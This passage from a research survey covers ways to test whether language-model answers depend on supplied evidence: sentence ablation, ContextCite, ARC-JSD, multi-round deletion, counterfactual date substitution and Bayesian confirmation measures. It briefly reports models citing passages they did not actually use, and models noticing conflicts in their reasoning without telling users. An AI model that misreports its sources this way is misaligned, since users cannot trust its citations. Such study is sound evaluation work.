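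Together, these shortcuts could make leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast as it is without them, and 30 times as fast as generating the answer. Using a smaller model is the riskiest shortcut for measuring dependence. A high correlation between the two models' scores means that they respond most to the same sentences, but it would be just as high if one model's scores were all a tenth of the other's. It therefore doesn't show how much the large model needed any sentence.

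Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, removed many sentences at once. Their program repeatedly draws a random selection of sentences, in which each sentence has an even chance of staying, and records the probability p of the original answer. It then fits a linear model:

log [p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v is 1 if its sentence is present and 0 if it is missing. Each w is that sentence's score, and b is a constant. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the answer. Log-odds suit a sum of weights because, unlike a probability, they have no upper or lower limit.

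In one example, the program fitted 98 sentence weights from only 32 runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of the weights to zero. Ordinary regression can't determine the weights from so few runs, because many sets of weights would fit the data perfectly. LASSO works because most answers depend on only a few sentences.

ContextCite's scores measure changes in log-odds, while the likelihood gap measures changes in log-probability. For the first footbridge model, removing the sentence with the year lowers the log-odds of "1931" by 7.78 and its log-probability by 3.89. For the second, the falls are 0.95 and 0.03. Log-odds magnify small changes in probability when the model is nearly certain, so a sentence that the model barely needs can look more important in ContextCite's scores than in the likelihood gap.

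The researchers tested ContextCite on two small models with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's probability fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. Attention-based scores did nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. In a separate test, they planted malicious instructions in the evidence, and ContextCite ranked them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

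The main test uses ablation, which means removing evidence, to check whether the scores predict the effect of removal. It shows that they do, but it can't show where an answer came from. ContextCite removes sentences in combinations, so it can also respond to duplicated evidence that leave-one-out misses. Shapley values, which divide credit among sources, share this advantage.

A later method learns to predict the effects of ablation from the model's attention weights. Once trained, it needs no new ablations for each answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) report in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that it performs about as well as methods that use many ablations.

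ARC-JSD, from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, goes back to removing one sentence at a time. At each token of the answer, it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens with and without the sentence, and then adds up the differences. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, then:

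JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the formula behind the persuasion score. JSD is zero when the distributions are identical and can't exceed 1 bit per token. If we treat the year as one token and group all other years into one alternative, removing the sentence with the year gives a JSD of 0.86 bits for the first footbridge model and 0.005 bits for the second.

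Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD with four models on three sets of questions, counting a result as correct if the top-scoring sentence was one that the dataset marked as evidence. Accuracy was about 10.7% higher on average than with other methods, including ContextCite, and ARC-JSD was up to three times as fast. With longer evidence, it is no faster than ContextCite with 32 runs, because it needs a run for every sentence. The dataset's labels mark the sentences that support the correct answer, so this test, like SelfCite's, measures how often the method finds supporting sentences, not whether the model's answer depended on them.

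| Method | What the program removes | Runs for 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Each sentence in turn | 101 |
| ContextCite | Random selections, about half the sentences each time | 32 to 256 |
| ARC-JSD | Each sentence in turn | 101 |
| SelfCite reward | The cited sentences, then everything else | 2 for each proposed citation |

Li and colleagues recommend reporting that the model used no evidence passage if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. That goes too far because a low score, like a small likelihood gap, shows only that the model could do without the sentence. The threshold may also need adjusting, since the published scores seem to use a different scale from the formula. One of the paper's examples gives a score of 41.86 for the four-word answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre", far more than the formula allows for so few tokens.

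### Removing cited evidence in rounds

All of these methods rescore a fixed answer. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Fact-Ablated Evaluation, which has the model answer again after each removal. In this fact-checking task, the model receives a claim and a list of numbered sentences. It says whether the sentences support the claim, refute it or don't contain enough information, and it cites sentences as evidence for its verdict.

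The program deletes the sentences the model cites, prompts the model again with the rest, and repeats this for four rounds. Deng and colleagues used only claims that the full list supports or refutes. A model that relied entirely on the list and cited everything relevant would switch to "not enough information" after the first deletion, so its accuracy, still measured against the original label, would drop to zero.

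If a₀ is the accuracy before any deletion, aᵣ the accuracy after round r and R the number of rounds, the three scores are:

Immediate Sensitivity = 1 − a₁ / a₀

End-State Retention = 1 − a_R / a₀

Ideal Offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_R) / R

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 claims right at first, then 40, 20, 10 and 10 in the four rounds. Its Immediate Sensitivity is 0.5, its End-State Retention is 0.875 and its Ideal Offset is 0.8. Higher is better for all three, including End-State Retention, where a high score means the model has retained little of its accuracy.

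Ideal Offset is flawed because it doesn't divide by the starting accuracy, so a model that gets every claim wrong from the start would score a perfect 1. On a set of climate claims, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had a slightly better Ideal Offset than GPT-4o-mini (94.1 compared with 92.8, out of 100), although its Immediate Sensitivity was slightly worse. Its starting accuracy was only 48.6%, compared with 65.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

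The main results come from FEVER, a collection of claims that people wrote and checked against Wikipedia. The table covers models that were not specifically trained for the task. The accuracies after deletion were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Accuracy at start (%) | After one round (%) | After four rounds (%) | Immediate Sensitivity | End-State Retention | Ideal Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
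| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 39.3 | 19.0 | 54.9 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.9 | 32.8 | 13.5 | 60.0 | 83.5 | 77.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2 | 27.5 | 3.8 | 67.0 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 20.1 | 1.3 | 75.2 | 98.3 | 90.7 |

Accuracy could also fall because a model switches from "supports" to "refutes", which would suggest guessing. Such switches were rare, with a rate of at most 2.98% for any model and dataset, so the falls mostly reflect models answering that there was too little information.

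### What can a surviving verdict mean?

Suppose a model classifies the claim that the footbridge opened in 1931 as supported by the evidence, and cites sentence 1. The program deletes that sentence, but the model's verdict stays the same. The model may have recalled the year from training or found it in another sentence, such as a transcript of a plaque. Or it may have taken the year from sentence 4 in the first place and cited sentence 1 by mistake, in which case the program deleted the wrong sentence.

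Deng and colleagues conclude that current models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence, but their results don't establish this for every model. Gemini got 20.1% of the claims right after one round of deletions but only 1.3% after four. If it had answered those 20.1% from memory, deleting more sentences should have made little difference. Gemini more likely had other relevant sentences to use, although it may also have become more likely to abstain as the list of sentences shrank.

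The first round left relevant sentences in place. On FEVER, the models initially cited only 65–70% of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence. Gemini cited less of the marked evidence than Llama did (66.7% compared with 69.4%) but had the higher Immediate Sensitivity, so the leftover sentences don't explain the differences between models. FEVER's annotators also did not mark every relevant sentence, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that leftover evidence makes it hard to isolate the effect of the models' memory.

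Memory is a more plausible explanation for Llama, which still got 26.7% of the FEVER claims right after four rounds. Its End-State Retention was 67.9 on FEVER and 72.9 on the climate claims, which both use Wikipedia as evidence, but about 93 on two sets of claims from scientific and medical sources. Llama probably learned more of the Wikipedia facts during training.

Deng and colleagues also looked for signs of memory use in the model's internal state. They compared the state after each deletion with the state when the model was given only the claim and told to use general knowledge. On three of the four datasets, the state moved towards the memory-only state as evidence was removed. Some of this movement is expected because an input with fewer sentences is more like an input with none. However, the internal state of a version trained to abstain moved less under the same procedure, so the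 shorter input is probably not the whole explanation.

Running the model with no sentences would help separate the explanations. If the model no longer gives the same verdict, the verdict depended on something left in the list, and leave-one-out on the remaining sentences might identify what. If the model still gives the same verdict, it can produce that verdict from memory or by guessing.

### Side effects of removal

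Removing a sentence also makes the input shorter, moves the later sentences forward and may damage the text around the gap. Any of these changes could affect the answer, even if the sentence's content didn't matter.

The length of the evidence can affect the answer because irrelevant text can distract a model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B answered questions more accurately when they gave it only the sentences that ContextCite scored highest. Removing an irrelevant sentence can therefore make a correct answer more probable, which gives the sentence a negative score.

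A passage's position also affects its influence, as it did for the hostile review in Nguyen and colleagues' film experiment. Removing the last passage in a list moves the one before it into the final position, where it may have more influence.

Removing evidence is most likely to break the text when the units removed are small. If a passage reads "The Mill Bridge is a footbridge. It opened in 1931", removing the first sentence leaves "It" with nothing to refer to. The answer may become less probable even though the year is still there. Repeated removal can create stranger inputs. Deng and colleagues stopped after four rounds partly because models then often began citing nonexistent sentence numbers.

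The most useful control is to remove the same amount of other text. DeYoung and colleagues removed random words, which on FEVER lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.034 on average. Removing the words with the most attention lowered it by only 0.037. Removing the words selected by LIME, an older method that also fits a simple model to the effects of many removals, lowered it by 0.212. In the footbridge example, an experimenter could measure the effect of removing the sentence with the year and subtract the effect of removing the sentence about ironwork.

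Other controls deal with particular side effects:

- Replacing the sentence with a placeholder of the same length keeps the other sentences in position, but the placeholder can itself change the model's predictions, as the nonsense sentence did in the ConSens example.
- Repeating the test with the passages in different orders averages out the effects of position, at the cost of more runs.
- Removing whole passages avoids dangling pronouns, but gives a less precise result.
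- Retraining the model on texts with parts missing makes such texts normal for it. An earlier method called ROAR does this with classifiers, but it would be very expensive for a large language model, and the retrained model would no longer be the one that gave the answer.

An experimenter can avoid most of these side effects by leaving the sentence in place and changing only the year.

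## What does altering the evidence show?

Counterfactual substitution replaces a fact in the evidence with a different one to see which one the model reports. In the footbridge example, an experimenter changes 1931 to 1958 everywhere in the passage and asks the question again. If the model now answers "1958", it took that year from the passage. If it still answers "1931", it got the year from somewhere else, most likely its parametric knowledge.

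### A choice between two years

Removing the passage takes away the evidence for 1931 without supplying evidence for another year. Suppose two models both learned the year in training. The first repeats whatever year the passage gives, and the second ignores the passage. Both answer "1931" with or without the passage, so removing it doesn't reveal the difference between them. When the year in the passage is changed to 1958, the first model answers "1958" and the second still answers "1931".

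The edit also makes the probabilities easier to interpret. As Abbas and colleagues point out, deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer. A model might then decline to answer, which lowers the probability of "1931" even if the model has memorized the year. After a substitution, the experimenter can compare the two years within a single run. If the model gives "1958" a probability of 0.90 and "1931" a probability of 0.06, the edited year is 15 times as probable. If the model became less likely to answer at all, both probabilities would fall, but their ratio would stay about the same.

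Some answers don't settle the matter, because the model gives a third year, declines to answer or mentions both years.

### The first automatic version

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues turned this kind of edit into an automatic test. They took questions whose answers were names, places, dates or numbers, and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage. In one example, they edited a passage about the First World War to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany, but the model still answered "Germany".

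They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. Their main score, the memorisation ratio, is the share of original answers among the answers that match either version:

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

If 100 edited passages produce 20 original answers, 60 substituted ones and 20 others, the ratio is 20/80, or 0.25.

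The models were versions of T5, an older language model, which the researchers had trained on the same collection of questions. When the answers had appeared in that training data, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Current models are much larger and learn from different data, so these figures are weak evidence about them.

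Two of the variations are still useful as controls. In one, the researchers replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". Although this creates no conflict, the model gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. Strict matching explains part of this, since 40% of a sample of those other answers were versions of the original name. The rest suggests that an edit can affect a model's answer even when it doesn't change the facts. In the other, they replaced answers with absurd ones. When they replaced a date or number with a name or place, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

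### How often did six open models answer from memory?

Abbas and colleagues compared detection methods on a set of answers and used substitution to find the source of those answers. Their program gave a model a question and five retrieved passages, then looked for a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages. It replaced that number throughout the passages and ran the model again. It skipped any number that also appeared in the question, because the model could have read it there.

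Most of the numbers were dates, which the program moved by 18 to 40 years, so a typical edit would change 1931 to 1958. The rate in the table has the same form as the memorisation ratio. It is the share of answers that gave the original number, out of all answers that gave either the original or the altered number.

| Model | Answers from memory | Rate (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2 | 0.6–2.6 |
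| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5 | 4.5–9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3 | 6.1–11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2 | 6.0–11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3 | 10.4–16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7 | 12.6–19.4 |

Within the Qwen family, larger models answered from memory more often. The evidence comes mainly from the smallest and largest models, since the intervals for the 3B, 7B and 14B models overlap. Factors other than size also matter, because Llama answered from memory almost twice as often as the Qwen model closest in size.

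Models usually cited passages even when they answered from memory. The four largest models did so in 89–100% of these answers, although the cited passages had been edited to give a different number. For example, when the edited passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, Qwen2.5-7B gave the true year, 1977, and cited three passages.

None of these rates is a fixed property of a model, because they depend on how far the experimenter moves the date:

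| Size of the edit | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3 | 17.6 |

The rate also depended on the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 5.4% with no worked examples and 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

The method also leaves many answers out. About 70% of the answers in the main dataset contained a suitable number, but only about a fifth did in two other datasets, one of long explanations and one of lists. A further 19–24% of cases were undecided because the new answer contained neither the original number nor the altered one.

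### Clues that survive the edit

The first version of this protocol changed the number in each passage's text but not in its title. If a passage was titled "2016 Summer Olympics" and its altered text gave 2029, a model that answered "2016" may have taken 2016 from the title, but the program counted the answer as coming from memory.

Abbas and colleagues discovered the mistake when they compared the program's labels with human judgements. The two disagreed in 18 of 97 cases, and the unedited titles explained 15 of those. In the original results, the true value was still visible in a title or the question for between 31% and 95% of the answers supposedly given from memory.

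Editing the titles and dropping the affected questions lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The researchers say the original error roughly doubled the rate, but the effect varied. Llama's rate fell by less than a third, from 22.3% to 15.7%, while the rate on the dataset of lists fell from 16.2% to 2.4%, a figure based on only three cases.

Other clues are harder to find by searching for the original number. Suppose the edited passage reads "The footbridge opened in 1958, four years before the flood of 1935". A model could work out the original year from the date of the flood.

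*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) names such leftover implications, along with memory, as reasons why a model might keep the original answer. Its experiments gave models a passage together with reasoning that led to a different answer. Asking for the answer in a separate call, instead of as a continuation of that reasoning, made the models follow the passage more often. To check whether memory or leftover implications explained this, the researchers ran the test with both edited and original passages. For two of the models, the increase was 45–59 percentage points with the edited passage and 53–62 points with the original. Memory and leftover implications always favour the original answer, so they can't explain both increases.

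### Reporting the edit while objecting to it

Qwen2.5-14B often repeated the edited number but flagged it as doubtful. Asked when the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the edited year, 2029, but added that the date seemed too late and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues found that this model gave both numbers and flagged a problem with the source in 140 cases, about a quarter of its records. Llama did so five times, Qwen2.5-7B once and the smaller models never.

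Four-fifths of these objections were to ordinary years that conflicted only with the model's memory, rather than to impossible dates. Even when the researchers moved dates by just two to five years, 7.9% of the 14B model's records contained an objection.

The published rates count these answers as following the passage. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate of answering from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three annotators read 120 of the model's answers, and their majority view differed from the program's label in 20 cases. In 15 of those, the model had repeated the edited number while objecting to it, and the annotators attributed the answer to memory. Both readings have some merit, since the number came from the passage and the objection came from memory, but a single label for the whole answer can't record both.

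Newer models also point out false information, but less often when it is plausible. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They chose 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that every model answered reliably without a document. They generated documents that argued for a wrong answer and asked the models to use them in tasks such as drafting a leaflet. The models pointed out the conflict almost every time when the document was least plausible, but about 25% of the time when it was most plausible.

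A model can detect the conflict without mentioning it to the user. In a multiple-choice version of the test, Gemini and two open models mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. An experimenter who reads only the final answer would therefore miss some of the conflicts the models detected.

### Cancer trials with reversed results

In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) both removed and substituted evidence. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary endpoint, the main outcome it was designed to test. The trials were published between 2005 and 2023, and the models had probably seen many of them in training.

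The models first received the title and abstract, then only the title, and then only the DOI, a code that identifies a publication but doesn't describe its results. To alter the evidence, the researchers reversed the reported result and changed as little else as possible, though thirteen titles also needed editing. Finally, the models received the reversed abstract with the trial's original DOI, which might trigger recall of the true result.

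| What the model received | GPT-5.2 (%) | Gemini 3 Flash (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| Title only | 82 | 88 | 79 |
| DOI only | 67 | 63 | 63 |
| Reversed title and abstract | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| Reversed title and abstract, original DOI | 99 | 97 | 95 |

The figures are accuracies, and in the last two rows, the reversed result counts as correct. A program that always answered "positive" would score 58.4% on the original trials.

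The models almost always followed the reversed abstracts. This is good evidence that their answers depended on a clearly stated result. It is weaker evidence about what happens when memory is strong, because the models may not have remembered most of the trials. Their accuracy with the DOI alone was only slightly better than always answering "positive". Their accuracy was higher with titles, but some titles hint at the outcome.

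Windisch and colleagues conclude that identifiers can occasionally compete with the text, because Gemini and Claude scored lower when the DOI was restored. Their scores fell by about one percentage point, or two to three trials out of 250, which could easily be due to chance. A DOI can also reveal the journal and year, which may correlate with the result. The researchers propose that future work give each trial another trial's DOI, which would help separate the effect of the journal and year from memory of the particular trial.

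### Plausibility and instructions

The same model can follow an edited passage nearly always or hardly ever, depending on how the experimenter presents it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put a false one-sentence statement before each of 450 factual questions, many about who directed a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave the false answer about 98% of the time or more.

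Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false statement less often when their own earlier answer appeared before it in the conversation. Claude followed it 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 84%. For the one-third of questions with the best-known subjects, both figures fell to about 71%.

Instructions had a much larger effect. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge. All five models followed the false statement every time when told to use the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it at very different rates:

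| Model | Followed the false statement when told to use its own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71 |

Without any statement, the models answered only 40–62% of the full set correctly, so these rates include many questions where the models had no correct answer from memory for the evidence to override.

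Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, also varied the plausibility of the passage. When told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% if the contradiction was implausible. One implausible passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. Even when told to use only the passage, the model was about 31 percentage points less accurate with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its knowledge.

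Swapping a single word can make a passage less plausible, because the surrounding text still fits the original answer. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) cites Xie and colleagues as suggesting that this makes models less likely to rely on such passages. An experimenter can rewrite the whole passage to fit the new fact, but this changes more than the fact being tested.

In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) used questions that require several linked facts and rewrote whole passages around invented names. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 59.1% with the original passages to 50.9% with the rewritten ones, although it was told to use only the passages. It scored zero with no passages, so its correct answers on the rewritten version must have come from the text.

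Memory could have helped with the original passages, but the rewriting may also have made the questions harder, so the fall of 8.2 points isn't an estimate of how often the model answered from memory. *MemoReason* (2026) warns that regenerated passages can change the sentence structure, the position of the evidence and the steps needed to reach an answer. A fair comparison needs original and edited versions that match in all these respects.

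### Does the edit create a new situation?

The main objection to counterfactual substitution is that it changes the situation it is supposed to explain. If a model has memorized the year 1931 and the original passage also gives 1931, the two sources agree. Changing the passage to 1958 makes them conflict, and the model may treat them differently than it did when they agreed. The table shows four ways a model that has memorized the year could behave.

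| How the model chooses its answer | Original passage | No passage | Passage changed to 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the passage if there is one | 1931 | 1931 | 1958 |
| Always uses memory | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 |
| Uses the passage unless it contradicts memory | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 |
| Uses memory unless the passage contradicts it | 1931 | 1931 | 1958 |

A model that uses the passage unless it contradicts memory took its original answer from the passage, but it appears to have used memory because it doesn't change its answer to 1958. A model that uses memory unless the passage contradicts it appears to have used the passage, because its answer changes to match the edit, even though its original answer came from memory.

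Abbas and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say their rates are better described as "resistance to contradicting evidence" than as provenance in general, and that rejecting an impossible date is good behaviour.

Studies of models' internal processing also give the objection some support. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on the internal values of Llama3-8B. Before the model had produced any of its answer, the classifier could tell with 90% accuracy whether a passage conflicted with the model's memory. The signal of conflict was clearest around the 14th layer, slightly earlier than the signal that predicted which source the model would use. The model may therefore detect the conflict before it chooses a source. However, the main test passages were made by swapping words, so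 the classifier may partly have detected awkward text.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier research on attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Some heads seemed to promote facts from the context and others to promote facts from the model's memory, but they could switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly.

Comparing edits of different sizes can address part of the problem. A model that always answers from memory should be as likely to reject 1933 as 2080, whereas one that uses the passage unless the conflict is too great might accept 1933. Results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest that the second pattern is common. The model kept its original answer in 16.3% of cases after the largest edits and in 4.6% after the smallest. If every answer that survived the smallest edits would also have survived the largest, about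 70% of those that survived the largest would have changed after the smallest. For the 14B model, the figure is about half. Resistance to a large edit is therefore poor evidence that a model ignored the original passage. Small edits are a better test, but they still create a conflict for a model that remembers the exact year.

No edit to the year can distinguish a model that always uses the passage from one that uses it only when it contradicts memory, because both give the same answer to every version. The difference matters for an answer's provenance, but both models' answers depend on the passage, since they would have been different if the passage had been different. Both models would also pass on a correction if a town found that its footbridge had really opened in 1958. If the test is meant to find out whether a model will accept corrected records, the conflict between the passage and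 memory is what the experimenter wants to study.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a similar limit on what edits can show about models that answer questions about images. If an edit removes the basis for an answer and the answer changes, the model responds to the edited feature, but the change doesn't show that the feature was necessary inside the model's computation. An unchanged answer may be reasonable if other parts of the image still support it.

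*FIDES* (2026) defends controlled edits on different grounds. In ordinary tests of a RAG system, a wrong answer may mean that the search component found poor passages or that the model ignored good ones. Giving the model a set passage and changing one fact in it rules out poor search as the cause. The paper goes too far when it treats any resulting fall in accuracy as a failure to follow the evidence, because an edit can also confuse the model or give it good reason to doubt the passage. Control edits can help detect confusion. An experimenter could write the original year in words, or change the year of the footbridge's repainting, and see whether the answer still changes.

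The objection is much weaker when the model has no memory of the fact. If a model gives "1931" a probability of only 0.02 without the passage, the edit contradicts little that the model remembers. If it then answers "1931" with the original passage and "1958" with the edited one, it almost certainly took both years from the text. Running the no-evidence baseline alongside the substitution identifies these cases. The objection still applies to answers the model could already give without the passage, which made up most of those that Abbas and colleagues traced to memory in Qwen2.5-7B.

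## What do philosophical measures of confirmation add?

An experiment that removes or alters evidence often produces two probabilities for the same answer, one with the evidence and one without it. A researcher can subtract them, divide them or compare their odds, and these scores can rank the same answers in different orders. Philosophers of science have argued about this choice for decades, because they want to know how much an observation supports a theory that it doesn't prove. They call the subject confirmation theory and a formula for the amount of support a confirmation measure.

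Most of these measures are Bayesian. Bayesians represent a person's confidence in a hypothesis as a number, called a credence, which should obey the rules of probability and change as evidence arrives.

### High probability and a rise in probability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) distinguishes two meanings of "confirmed". Firmness, Rudolf Carnap's term, is how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence. Relevance is how much the evidence raised or lowered the hypothesis's probability.

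Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a positive test raises a patient's probability of having it to 5%. The test confirms, in the relevance sense, the hypothesis that the patient is ill, even though illness is still improbable. It also counts against the hypothesis that the patient is healthy, since the probability of that fell from 99.9% to 95%.

Dependence on evidence resembles relevance. If the footbridge model with strong memories gives "1931" a probability of 0.95 both with no passage and with a passage about the ironwork, its answer is firm, but the passage added no support. We therefore can't tell whether evidence mattered from the model's confidence with that evidence alone.

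Bayesians largely agree that evidence e confirms a hypothesis h in the relevance sense when P(h | e) is greater than P(h). They disagree about how to measure how strongly e confirms h.

### Six measures

Eells and Fitelson (2000), in *Measuring Confirmation and Evidence*, describe the difference measure as the most standard one:

d = P(h | e) − P(h)

The log-ratio measure uses the factor by which the evidence multiplied the probability:

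r = log [P(h | e) / P(h)]

The log-likelihood ratio compares how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence with how well its denial (¬h) does:

l = log [P(e | h) / P(e | ¬h)]

If a town history would give 1931 with a probability of 0.9 when that is the right year, and 0.01 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 90 and l is 4.50. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of the hypothesis after the evidence are its earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. So l is also the change in log-odds:

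l = log [P(h | e) / P(¬h | e)] − log [P(h) / P(¬h)]

Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure fits the same comparison between −1 and 1:

[P(e | h) − P(e | ¬h)] / [P(e | h) + P(e | ¬h)]

If L is the likelihood ratio, this equals (L − 1) / (L + 1). It always ranks cases in the same order as l.

The measure s, from Christensen and Joyce, compares the hypothesis's probability if the evidence is true with its probability if the evidence is false:

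s = P(h | e) − P(h | ¬e)

The last measure, Z, comes from Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*. It divides the change by the largest change that was possible in that direction:

Z = [P(h | e) − P(h)] / [1 − P(h)] if the probability rises

Z = [P(h | e) − P(h)] / P(h) if it falls

When evidence raises a probability, Z is the share of the remaining doubt that it removed.

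### Three cases, four orders

Suppose evidence raises the probability of three different answers as follows. The logarithms are natural.

| Case | Before | After | d | r | l | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 3.81 | 6.09 | 0.898 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.40 | 0.900 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 4.61 | 4.62 | 0.0099 |

The four measures rank the cases in four different orders:

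- d: A, B, C
- r: C, A, B
- l: A, C, B
- Z: B, A, C

C comes first on r because its probability rose a hundredfold, and last on d because it rose by only one percentage point. B comes first very narrowly on Z because the evidence removed nine-tenths of the doubt. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure gives 0.995, 0.833 and 0.980 for A, B and C, which ranks them in the same order as l.

The table leaves out s because two probabilities aren't enough to calculate it. It equals d divided by P(¬e), so it also depends on how much one expected the evidence. In case A, s must lie between 0.88 and 0.90. In case B, it could be anything from 0.09 to 0.99, so B could rank above or below A.

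These differences would affect an audit. Suppose the cases were answers to three questions, and an auditor wanted to flag the one that depended least on its evidence. The auditor would flag C using d or Z, but B using r or l.

The choice of measure matters much less for a single answer to a single question, because the no-evidence probability is fixed. d, r, l and Z all increase with the probability after the evidence, so they rank competing passages in the same order. The measures disagree on the order when a test pools answers with different no-evidence probabilities, as most tests of detectors do. An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so switching from l to Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, which gives the same order, can't change it, but switching from l to d can.

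### When an argument depends on the measure

In *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity*, Fitelson (1999) showed that many arguments in confirmation theory implicitly assume a particular measure. An argument might hold for d but fail for r, for example. Fitelson called this the problem of measure sensitivity. All seven arguments he examined hold for d, but he found no compelling reason to prefer d to l.

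Brössel (2013), in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*, compared nine measures of confirmation on four prominent arguments and found that none validates all four. The arguments concern hypotheses with irrelevant additions, the paradox of the ravens (whether a white shoe can confirm that all ravens are black), confirmation as an extension of logic, and the assessment of theories. If all four arguments are sound, none of the nine measures can be the single correct one.

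The argument about irrelevant additions applies to AI answers. Suppose a passage raises the probability that the footbridge opened in 1931 from 0.02 to 0.98. Now add a claim with a probability of 0.5 that the passage has no bearing on, such as that the architect was left-handed. The passage raises the probability of the combined statement from 0.01 to 0.49. Most confirmation theorists think the passage should confirm the combined statement less than the original one.

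| Measure | Opened in 1931 | Opened in 1931, and the architect was left-handed |
|---|---|---|
| d | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| r | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| l | 7.78 | 4.56 |
| Z | 0.98 | 0.48 |

Only r gives both statements the same score, because both probabilities rose by a factor of 49.

The likelihood gap has the same formula as r, so it has the same flaw. Suppose a model answers "It opened in 1931, and its architect was left-handed", and the passage doesn't change the probability of the second clause. The tokens in that clause then add nothing to the gap, so the whole answer scores the same as if it had stopped at the year. Averaging over tokens would lower the score, but by just as much for harmless filler. Splitting the answer into separate claims and scoring each one is safer.

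### The case for the log-likelihood ratio

One argument for l is that it gives equal credit to equally good sources. Suppose the probability that 1931 is the right year starts at 0.02, and three sources then each report 1931. Each report is 49 times as probable if the year is right as if it is wrong. The sources are independent: once we know whether the year is right, learning what one source reported doesn't change the probability of the other reports.

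| | First source | Second source | Third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the report | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.9996 |
| d | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| r | 3.22 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| l | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Z | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

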